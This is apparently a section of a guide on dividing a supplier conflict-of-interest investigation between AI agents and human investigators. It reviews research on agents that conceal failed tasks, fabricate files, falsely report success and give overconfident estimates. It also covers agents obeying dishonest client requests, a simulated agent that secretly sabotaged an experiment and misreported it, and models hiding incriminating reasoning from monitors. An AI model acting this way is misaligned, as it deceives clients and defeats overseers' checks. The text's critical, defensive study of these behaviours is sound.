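The best-known evidence comes from forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints or other traces for the police. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used that error in an experiment, reported in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. For each of five experienced examiners, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They presented the pair as the prints from the Mayfield case and told the examiner to ignore this background. Three of the five now said that the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

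Five examiners are too few to estimate a rate, but the design is persuasive because the same examiners judged the same prints and only the story changed. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, found something similar with DNA. In a real criminal case, analysts who knew that another defendant had accused a suspect concluded that the DNA could not exclude him. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without the background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias, since the original analysts may have differed from the others in other ways, but it does show how much trained people can disagree about the same evidence.

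An investigator hired to find a hidden interest knows from the start whom the company suspects, so she is more likely to see the manager and the director in a blurred photograph of two men at a restaurant. The company could instead ask someone who knows nothing of the case to compare the photograph with portraits of several people.

Context also affects software, as when the model favoured the first show in the list. But this is much easier to test in software than in people. Dror and colleagues needed years-old cases that the examiners wouldn't recognise. A client can run an agent once with the suspicion in the instruction and once without it, and compare the answers the same afternoon.

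### Is the preference for people only an aversion to algorithms?

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people reject machine judgments that are better than their own. The machines were mostly simple statistical formulas, which were usually more accurate than people. In a review of 136 studies that compared the two at predicting human health and behaviour, formulas were on average 10% more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite this review and ask why people so often choose a person's prediction anyway.

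In five studies, a total of 2,367 participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was a stranger. In three studies, participants predicted how well business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. The model made the same predictions from the same information. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model had done, others saw how well the human had done, and others saw both or neither. In one study, everyone saw both.

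The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. In the groups that saw both sets of results, 83% of participants had seen the model do better, yet these groups were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human. Most participants who reported equal confidence in both chose the human.

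In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise, then measured how far each person moved as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. At those averages, someone who started at 143 pounds would have ended at 152 in the first group and 149 in the second. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when predicting hit songs and romantic attraction.

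Both results can be true, because the participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In another of these experiments, the researchers used Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, again without showing anyone past results, and asked participants whose estimate should decide their bonus. In one group, 88% preferred the algorithm to another participant, and in a second group, 66% preferred it to themselves. People apparently start out willing to rely on an algorithm, though somewhat less so when the alternative is their own judgment, and lose confidence quickly once they see it err.

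A company that gives up on agents after one bad report may be making this mistake, especially if it would forgive an investigator for the same error. But the experiments show that preferring the human is irrational only where the algorithm is known to be better. Dietvorst and colleagues had measured the errors of both the algorithm and the humans, and nobody has done this for agents and investigators. The type of error matters too. A forecast that misses by ten places is evidence only that the formula is imperfect. If an agent claims to have read files it never opened, its account of its own work can be false, and the company has reason to doubt every similar claim in the report. Agents misled in four-fifths of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so some distrust of such claims is justified. Distrust of an agent's search of the register is less justified if anyone can repeat the search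 in two minutes.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

An agent can also be dishonest on the client's behalf. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people privately roll a die and earn more for reporting a higher number. In a first experiment with 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, and to about half among those who chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them obtain a lie without spelling it out.

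The researchers then asked 390 people to write ordinary instructions for an agent and gave these to 975 human agents and to GPT-4. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from a person. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 complied with 93% of the fully dishonest requests and humans with 42%, even though the humans earned a bonus for complying. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, GPT-4 complied with 61% and humans with 26%. Both humans and GPT-4 followed more than 96% of the honest requests.

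Three other models also complied with 79% to 98% of the dishonest requests in the die game. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that the best remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instruction, and that general reminders about honesty did less. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often.

These experiments measured lies told for the client, so they don't show that an agent is more likely than a person to deceive the client. When the client's request is honest, the difference between agents and people nearly disappears. But a company that suspects an employee of wrongdoing may be angry and ask for something improper without saying so outright. If it writes "get his bank records, whatever it takes", a human investigator may refuse to impersonate the employee to the bank, and she has no duty to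 follow an unlawful instruction. The die and tax games suggest that a company should not count on software to refuse as often.

### How little direct comparison exists

A fair test would give agents and professional investigators the same cases, with answers the testers already knew, and record the links each found, the innocent people each implicated, how accurately each reported what it had searched, and the cost. Palmieri and colleagues cite no such test, and they say that the field lacks even a standard public benchmark for comparing AI systems.

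The closest comparison in their review is a multiple-choice quiz on computer security, given to 25 models and 30 human experts. GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while the experts averaged 72.24%. A second test used tasks modelled on the work of security analysts, who sort incoming reports, search for context and write up what they find. No model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard acceptable to analysts. The two tests used different tasks and measures, so they don't give a single ranking of people and machines, but they suggest that exam scores are a poor guide to investigative skill. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models would probably do better on both tests.

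There is even less evidence on how often agents invent information. AI researchers use "hallucination" for false content that a model presents as fact. More than twenty of the 74 studies mention it as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a system built for this kind of investigation. That study reported a rate of 4%, which Palmieri and colleagues attribute to favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. They also found that researchers had tested agentic systems only where nobody was trying to mislead them, but a supplier with something to hide might well plant a false profile or a misleading web page. Palmieri and colleagues selected the studies partly by expert judgment, so another search might find other measurements.

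### Letting the agent gather and a person sign

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying, reporting and supporting decisions. They call this the most defensible near-term arrangement on current evidence. In the supplier case, an agent would search the registers, and a named investigator would check the findings and sign the report. The company would then have someone who owes it a duty to disclose what she knows and who can answer questions about the checks.

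It would gain much less if she signed without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates and stop looking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied it in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only their instruments. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring and missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed some of its recommendations that were wrong and that their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted.

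Both errors could occur in an investigation. The investigator might accept the agent's identification of the two men in the photograph without comparing the faces carefully. She is even more likely to accept "no other links" without checking, because there is nothing in front of her to examine. To check it, she would have to choose and read some filings herself, including ones the agent didn't mention.

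Experts can also give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions and advice to 70 people who worked in American national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from a person, but the public did better with advice from an algorithm because the professionals had largely ignored it. A veteran investigator might dismiss a true link because it came from software. If she writes down her own view of a document before she sees the agent's conclusion, the company can at least tell later whether she followed the agent, overruled it or reached the same view independently.

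Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An investigator who can edit an agent's report will probably be more willing to work with the agent, but her edits don't prove that she checked anything.

A client who hires a human investigator may still get work done by a language model. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which participants played games and could leave their decisions to a language model. When the other players couldn't tell whether participants had done this, participants handed over 41% of their decisions on average. Professional investigators may behave differently from players in a game, but a client should still ask which parts of a report came from a model.

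### Dividing the supplier investigation

The division of work below is based on what agents and human investigators can each do and how easily the company can catch their mistakes. It is a judgment, since direct comparisons are lacking, and may change as agents improve.

| Kind of task | Agent, human or both | Reason | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching many records | Agent, in several runs | Volume, and repetition costs little | Find every filing that names either man |
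| Looking up one public fact | Agent | Anyone can repeat the lookup | Find the two registered addresses |
| Sending a routine request | Agent | The recipient can confirm it | Request the filing |
| Visiting a place or interviewing someone | Human | Needs presence and unplanned questions | Visit the shared address |
| Identifying a person | Both | Either can be wrong, and context can mislead | Decide who owns the accounts and who is in the photograph |
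| Reporting that nothing else exists | Both | Gaps in a search are hard to see | Sample the filings behind "no other links" |
| Making an accusation | Human | Serious harm if wrong, and someone must answer for it | Put the findings to the manager |

The agent should go first, because its results may make an expensive investigator unnecessary. The company could have it search the registers and filings, without mentioning misconduct in the instruction, and then repeat the search with the names spelled differently. If the two men's addresses differ, no one needs to visit the building. If they match, an investigator can find out within a day whether the address is a home or a mail-forwarding office.

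Someone who has not yet read the agent's conclusions should check the photograph and the usernames. She could compare the photograph with portraits of the manager, the director and several strangers, and look for details that tie each account to its supposed owner. She should then read a sample of the filings before signing any statement about other links.

A person should also talk to the manager. He may say that he disclosed the interest when he joined and that his former supervisor approved it, and somebody would then have to find the supervisor and ask.

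## Instructing the agent and questioning it afterwards

A client can ask for something impossible without knowing it. The registry's website may be down when the company's agent tries to request the filing, or the supplier may never have submitted one. The agent should then report that it failed. In tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues, most agents usually gave an answer without mentioning the failure. The company can make such reports less common by wording its instruction well, and it can catch some of the rest by asking specific questions afterwards, but it still needs to check what the agent reports.

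### When the task is impossible

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave 200 tasks to agents built on eleven models, all of which newer models have since replaced. The tasks were simple, such as answering a question from an attached file or downloading and analysing a document, but the researchers had made each one impossible as stated, for example by disabling the tool that opens files. The instructions did not encourage lying. An AI judge then checked whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

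They call a failure to disclose it "agentic upward deception", after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. In their notation, it occurs when Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the client's goal, R is the final report and τ is the full record of what the agent did. Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks failed, so the inequality holds only when the report shows a success and the record shows a failure. Like the definition of false success, this one doesn't require intent. Some logs do suggest that the agent had noticed the problem. In one task, the log recorded that the agent had found no dose for a drug, but the agent then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation.

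| What was wrong | Average share of runs that concealed it | Average share with a fabricated file |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | – |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | – |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% | – |
| There was no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The document did not exist online | 60.7% | 45.0% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without mentioning the switch. The last column is the most alarming for a client, because the company might send its lawyer a filing that the agent invented and saved under the right name. The count is also lenient, because a file with any hint that it was synthetic counted as honest.

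Models differed widely in how often they concealed a failure. With the reading tool broken, GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5% of runs and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but it concealed a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains GPT-5's better results. If so, the training did not carry over fully even to a closely related failure. Today's models may have quite different rates, but tools still break and files still go missing as often as before.

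### What better wording achieves

Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the worse models. Many of the original tasks required a strict answer format, such as a choice from fixed options. When the researchers removed that requirement, concealed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A form with no space for "I couldn't open the file" apparently encourages agents to fill it in anyway. If the company wants its findings in a table, it should allow "could not establish" in every cell, although the researchers did not test this.

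Guo and colleagues also told the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything abnormal promptly. On the tasks with an attached file, concealment fell from 63.8% to 25%, from 83.3% to 50% and from 77.5% to 30%. They call the reductions limited, which seems too harsh for an instruction that is so easy to add and that removed between 40% and 61% of the concealed failures. But a client still can't rely on an agent that hides a quarter of its failures.

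*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The tool cut concealment from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Shorter tasks may help a little. Agents that had to download a document but not analyse it concealed a failed download less often (70% instead of 90% for DeepSeek, but 60% instead of 62.5% for GLM-4.5), though two of the three models fabricated slightly more files. The company could still separate the request for the filing from the search for links, if only because a separate report on the request is easier to check.

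### Say what counts, and leave out the suspicion

"Hidden interest" could mean shares, a loan, a relative on the payroll or a long friendship. Unless the company says which it means, the agent will probably choose for itself. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet in 36 runs. They asked for special attention to long-term growth in some runs, to resilience in others, and to neither in the rest. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. But neither agent asked what the client meant by growth, and their rankings differed. In the growth reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent preferred Microsoft all four times, after allowing for risk or predictability, while the Anthropic agent preferred Alphabet both times because it was growing faster.

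Telling an agent what you suspect can do more damage than leaving a term vague. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of fictional documents and knew the right answer to each question. An agent might have to find out who wrote a set of tables, using at most eight searches and document openings. In one version the client added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

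Although this sentence expresses doubt and requests a check, it reduced the share of correct answers by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next lost 34 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost between 15 and 22. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They excluded a tenth model because too many of its responses were missing.

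A wrong guess in the instruction affected the models at different stages. The two GPT models became much less likely to find any document that supported the right answer. Qwen3-Next usually found one but opened it less often than without the guess, and the other three usually opened one but still answered wrongly more often. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, is one possible explanation. Another, for the GPT models, is that an agent given a name will search for it, and a keyword search for "Maren Corvane" returns pages about Maren Corvane. Searching a company register by name works in much the same way.

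The test documents were only a sentence or two long, so the size of the effect may be different in real investigations. A correct guess generally improved accuracy, but a company that already knew its suspicion was correct would not need an investigation. The company has to name the manager and the director to the agent, but it can leave out what it thinks they did.

Reading the agent's list of searches won't necessarily show whether the client's wording has slanted the report. In Sharma and Suchdev's test, the Anthropic agent chose different search words under different priorities, but neither agent's cited sources differed detectably. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) reports that what users had said about themselves showed more clearly in the final recommendations than in the agents' requests for information. Comparing a run that mentions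 the suspicion with one that doesn't is a better test.

### Contrary evidence and a list of what was read

Xiao and Yu also told agents that had received the wrong guess to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and the two GPT models improved too. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. Telling Qwen3-Next instead to read at least one source for each candidate answer barely changed its accuracy. Asking for contrary evidence is worthwhile, but it does not justify telling the agent what the client suspects.

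The company should start repeat searches in a new session. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten earlier steps that led nowhere, and others an equally long record of neutral steps. Eight of nine models were less likely to change their approach after the dead-end record than after the neutral one, seven of them by 4 to 17 points and Qwen3-Next by 63.5. An agent that has spent an hour investigating a man who merely shares the director's name may keep investigating him if the company just tells it to carry on.

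The company should ask the agent for one list of the documents it opened and another of those it found but did not open. A vague request to describe the scope of the work is too weak. When Smyth and colleagues made such a request in OverclaimBench, most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. An agent can falsify the lists too, but each entry is a specific claim that someone can check against the transcript.

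### How much authority to grant

The agent needs only read access for the search itself. Enforcing this limit in the software is safer than relying on the instruction, because an agent that ignores the instruction still can't send email from an account it has no access to. But removing a tool also makes some tasks impossible, and the agents without a download tool often pretended to have used one. The client should therefore state in the instruction what the agent can't do and ask it to report any step that this prevents.

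Requesting the filing is riskier, since it costs money and the agent might choose the wrong company. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mistake with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations were under that name. On average, 36 older agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations, and in 54% when it showed only one but gave the total as two.

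Adding a line to the agents' standing instructions that limited them to what the user's words authorised reduced the 54% to 9%, but it also made agents hesitate when only one reservation existed. The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead when the search listed or counted a second reservation. When the search showed the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Almost any careful person would have done the same, so better models can't make up for a search tool that gives no sign of the second record.

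A detail that distinguishes the records did help. In a simulated shop with two customers of the same name and postcode, agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations when the search returned that customer first. Zhao and colleagues then made the search tool require a street address before it returned any account. This prevented every such error when the user gave the right street, and the agents completed as many tasks as when there was only one customer. The company should likewise give the supplier's registration number and the two men's dates of birth.

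Before the agent takes a step that can't be reversed, the company should see and approve exactly what the agent is about to submit. For the filing, that means the completed form with the company number and the fee. A general question such as "Shall I proceed?" is not enough. An undo function is a poor substitute for approval, because a client who doesn't know about a mistake won't undo it. Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 agents. Of the 12 that went ahead when the search had counted two records, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the cases.

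A spending limit belongs with the bank or card issuer, where the agent can't raise it. A prepaid card holding the registry's fee would do. Payment companies have also begun to develop signed mandates for agents. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, the client digitally signs either a statement of what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price, or an approval of one particular purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from the following month, instead has the agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it. Both were designed for shopping, so a public registry may accept neither, in which case an employee can pay the fee. A mandate proves what the client allowed, which can matter in a payment dispute, but it doesn't show that the agent chose the right filing.

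### A draft commission

The company could identify the manager as Person A, the director as Person B and the supplier as Company C, with dates of birth and the registration number, and then write:

1. Report whether public records show any of the following between Person A and either Person B or Company C: shares, directorships, loans, family ties, shared addresses, joint ownership of another company.
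2. Search the registers and websites on the attached list. The search is complete when you have opened every filing that names either person or Company C, or recorded why you could not.
3. If a step fails or a record is missing, write "could not do" and copy the error message. A report with gaps is acceptable. Do not guess, and do not use a substitute source without saying so.
4. If several people or companies match a name, stop and ask.
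5. For each finding, give the source, its date and its exact wording. State separately what you infer from it, including how you know it concerns the right person.
6. For each apparent link, look for evidence that it concerns someone else or has an ordinary explanation. Report these searches even if they found nothing.
7. List every search term, every document opened and every document found but not opened, including those handled by subagents.
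8. Read public pages only. Do not log in, create accounts, contact anyone or pay for anything.

This wording weakens the suggestion of wrongdoing but does not remove it, because an agent could guess the purpose from the first item. The client asks for the filing in a separate instruction: "Prepare a request for this filing by Company C. Show me the completed form and the fee, and submit it only after I approve. The task is done when the registry's site lists the request. Report its reference number, or write 'not submitted'."

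### What direct questions bring out

Even careful instructions can lead to a false report, and the company would naturally question the agent next. This sometimes works well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, secretly disabled the central step and then reported a successful run. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary left out any changes, the agent admitted what it had done.

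Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for striking failures, and one transcript can't show how often such questions succeed. Covert interference was also rare outside this model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did it in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did it once, and ten others never did in 200 runs. But the questions were good ones, because the agent could leave the change out of a summary without writing anything false, but would have had to lie outright to deny it when answering the lead.

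OpenAI has tried to train models to make such admissions. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user and then writes a separate "confession". In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the answer's score, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

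Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessions work because an honest admission is easier to write and verify than a convincing lie. In one experiment, OpenAI asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

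OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. A client can ask any agent for a similar confession, but should expect less from a model that hasn't been trained to confess. Barak and colleagues found that, before training, their model was more likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

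According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. An agent that misread the registry's page and believes the request went through will say that it did. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. The company should therefore take an admission seriously and give a denial very little weight. An admission can still be wrong, though. Xiao and Yu cite experiments in which pressure from users changed models' stated answers, so "Which filings did you open?" is a better question than "You never opened those filings, did you?"

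### Stated confidence

Clients often ask an agent how sure it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the answer is on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent produced a solution, a second agent running on the same model inspected the solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
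|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished working solutions from failed ones. Given one of each, GPT's estimates would have ranked the working one higher about 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. When the three estimated the chance of success before any work began, they agreed on the outcome of 87% of the tasks but were right on only 13% of those.

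Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates when they told the second agent to look for faults instead of asking it whether the solution was correct. Among solutions that failed, the share given at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance. The fault-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information and gave the repair 25%. The repair failed. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

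*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded actual success, but considers it useful for ranking cases. The results of Kaddour and colleagues cast doubt on even that use for hard tasks. Training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its results and obtained a usable early warning of which tasks it would fail, though so far only in small text-based environments. For now, if the agent is "90% sure" that the photograph shows the director, the company should not use 90% in any calculation. At most, it can use the statement to decide which finding to check first.

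### Written reasoning

A client may be able to read the model's reasoning as well as question it, but the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and according to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier studies each covered at most four models.

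More recent evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to whether it behaved well. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Astra doesn't necessarily behave worse than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear that a technique used in Astra will spread to other companies and eventually make models' reasoning unreadable to people.

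Most clients see at best a summary of the agent's reasoning. The company should follow up any admission it finds there, such as a note that the registry's page never loaded, but it shouldn't be reassured if it finds none.

### Five questions for the supplier case

The company could put these questions to the agent after reading its report:

1. "Which documents on your list did you not open, or open only in part, and which searches returned an error?" This bears on the claim that there are no other links.
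2. "What did the registry's site display after you submitted the request, and what is the reference number?" The answer gives the company something to quote when it contacts the registry.
3. "For the address, the usernames and the photograph, what did you see, and what did you infer about who the people are?" The agent may have seen only two accounts with the same name and two men at a table.
4. "Did you or a subagent replace a source, create or change a file, contact anyone or take any other step that the report leaves out?" This is the kind of question that exposed the disabled experiment.
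5. "What is wrong with this report? For each finding, look for the error that would overturn it." The company should give this one to a new agent, preferably on a different model, together with the report and the documents behind it.

The company should ask the first four questions in the original session, where the agent still has its record of the work, and before telling it that anyone doubts the report. If an answer contradicts the report, the company needs to find out which is true, and asking the agent a third time won't settle that.

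## Checking reported actions against independent records

A browser agent running on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. It entered a username and password and clicked the Login button. The page then showed a "Logout" link, and the agent correctly noted that this meant the login had worked. But it clicked the link and logged itself out. In its final report, the agent wrote, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login," although it was no longer logged in.

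In *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a program checked whether an agent had logged in to a website. A run counted as a success only if the final page showed "Logout". This test was set beforehand, and the agent was not told about it. In 34 of 89 runs (38%), the agent reported success although the page failed the test. The agent read the same final page as the program, so it had all the evidence it needed. But it had no fixed test of what a successful login should look like, so it took a link for logging in as confirmation that it had succeeded.

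The exact figure of 38% means little, because the rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions and fell to zero in 26 runs after the author added three harmless links at the top of the page, which moved the Logout link away from where the agent tended to click. Nobody else has repeated the test, and the company that hosted the model has since withdrawn it. Two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, passed the login task every time but often failed at three others. In 160 runs, they falsely reported success 91 times and never reported a failure. Mistral Small can report a failure, at least when it is obvious, and did so in 18 of 20 runs when the author cut off the session halfway through the login.

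Under the company's instruction, the filing is done only when the registry's site lists the request, and someone other than the agent now has to check the site.

### Which records deserve more weight

The company may have several kinds of evidence that the agent requested the filing. They are listed here with the strongest first.

| Evidence | In the supplier case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
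| End state in the outside system | The registry's site lists the request | Someone else made the request, or it is for the wrong company |
| Confirmation from the other party | The registry emails the company | The email is automatic and the request later fails |
| Log or receipt that the agent cannot write | The runtime recorded the form and the site's reply | The registry rejected the request afterwards |
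| Transcript | The agent's messages and the site's reply | The same, or the agent altered the record |
| Final report | "I have requested the filing" | Any of the above, or the agent never sent the form |

The order depends on how far the evidence is from the result the client wanted and how much of the evidence the agent could have written. The registry's list of requests is the result itself. A confirmation is a statement about that result by someone the agent doesn't control. It should go directly to the company, because the agent could misquote or invent one. A log covers only the agent's side, so it can't show what the registry did after the form arrived.

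A transcript contains much the same information as a log, but some agents can edit the files that store it. That is how OpenAI's agents could fake tool calls in the Hugging Face incident. A transcript is as reliable as a log if the runtime stores it where the agent can't edit it. The final report is the least reliable record because the agent wrote all of it.

Some actions leave no end state to check, so a log is the best evidence that they happened. Opening a filing, for example, changes nothing at the registry. A log is also the best evidence of an action that the agent later reversed. In the login case, the final page proves that the task failed, but only the record of clicks shows that the agent was briefly logged in. An end state also doesn't show who caused it. If a colleague requested the same filing last month, the company needs to compare the date and reference number before crediting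 the agent with the request.

Such checks are often quick. In *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* (2026), a blogger describes an agent that tidied a folder of notes and reported 474 deletions. The folder was under version control, so a program had recorded every change to the files. The blogger counted the deletions in that record, opened four files that the agent claimed to have kept, compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes, and found the agent's report accurate.

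### How often a claim of success is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success mainly on tau2-bench, a public test in which agents handle requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company while another program plays the customer. Eight families of models produced 9,876 runs. After each run, the test compares the final state of the system with the state it should be in, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

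Advani sorted the agents' 1,730 failed runs by searching the last message in each for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. In 616 failures the agent only claimed success, and in 753 it only admitted the problem or handed the customer over. The other 361 messages matched both sets of phrases or neither. A human reader checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with the label in 91.5%.

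False successes were therefore 36% of failures. But a client who receives the message "Your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed. The client needs the share of all claims of success that are false:

false successes ÷ (false successes + true successes) = 616 ÷ (616 + 8,146) = 7%

| Task area | Runs | True successes | Failures | False successes | Share of success claims that are false |
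|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 3,134 | 895 | about 421 | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 8,146 | 1,730 | 616 | 7% |

This calculation assumes that the agents claimed success in every run that succeeded. If they sometimes didn't, the true share is higher. The 361 unclear failures could also raise the overall figure, to 977 out of 9,123, or 11%, if all of them contained a claim of success. But some of the 616 messages may be true but incomplete, since an agent that issued a refund and forgot a second change the customer wanted would probably count as a false success.

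The share of success claims that are false also depends heavily on how often the agent fails. In AppWorld, a second test that Advani used, agents built on older models such as GPT-4o carried out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, then entered "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs never entered "fail", so Advani looked only at the other two. These two entered "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an entry. They entered "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success claims were false. That is ten times the share in tau2-bench, mainly because these agents failed much more often. A client who has tried an agent only on easy jobs can expect its claims to be less reliable on hard ones.

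In tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned in writing that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

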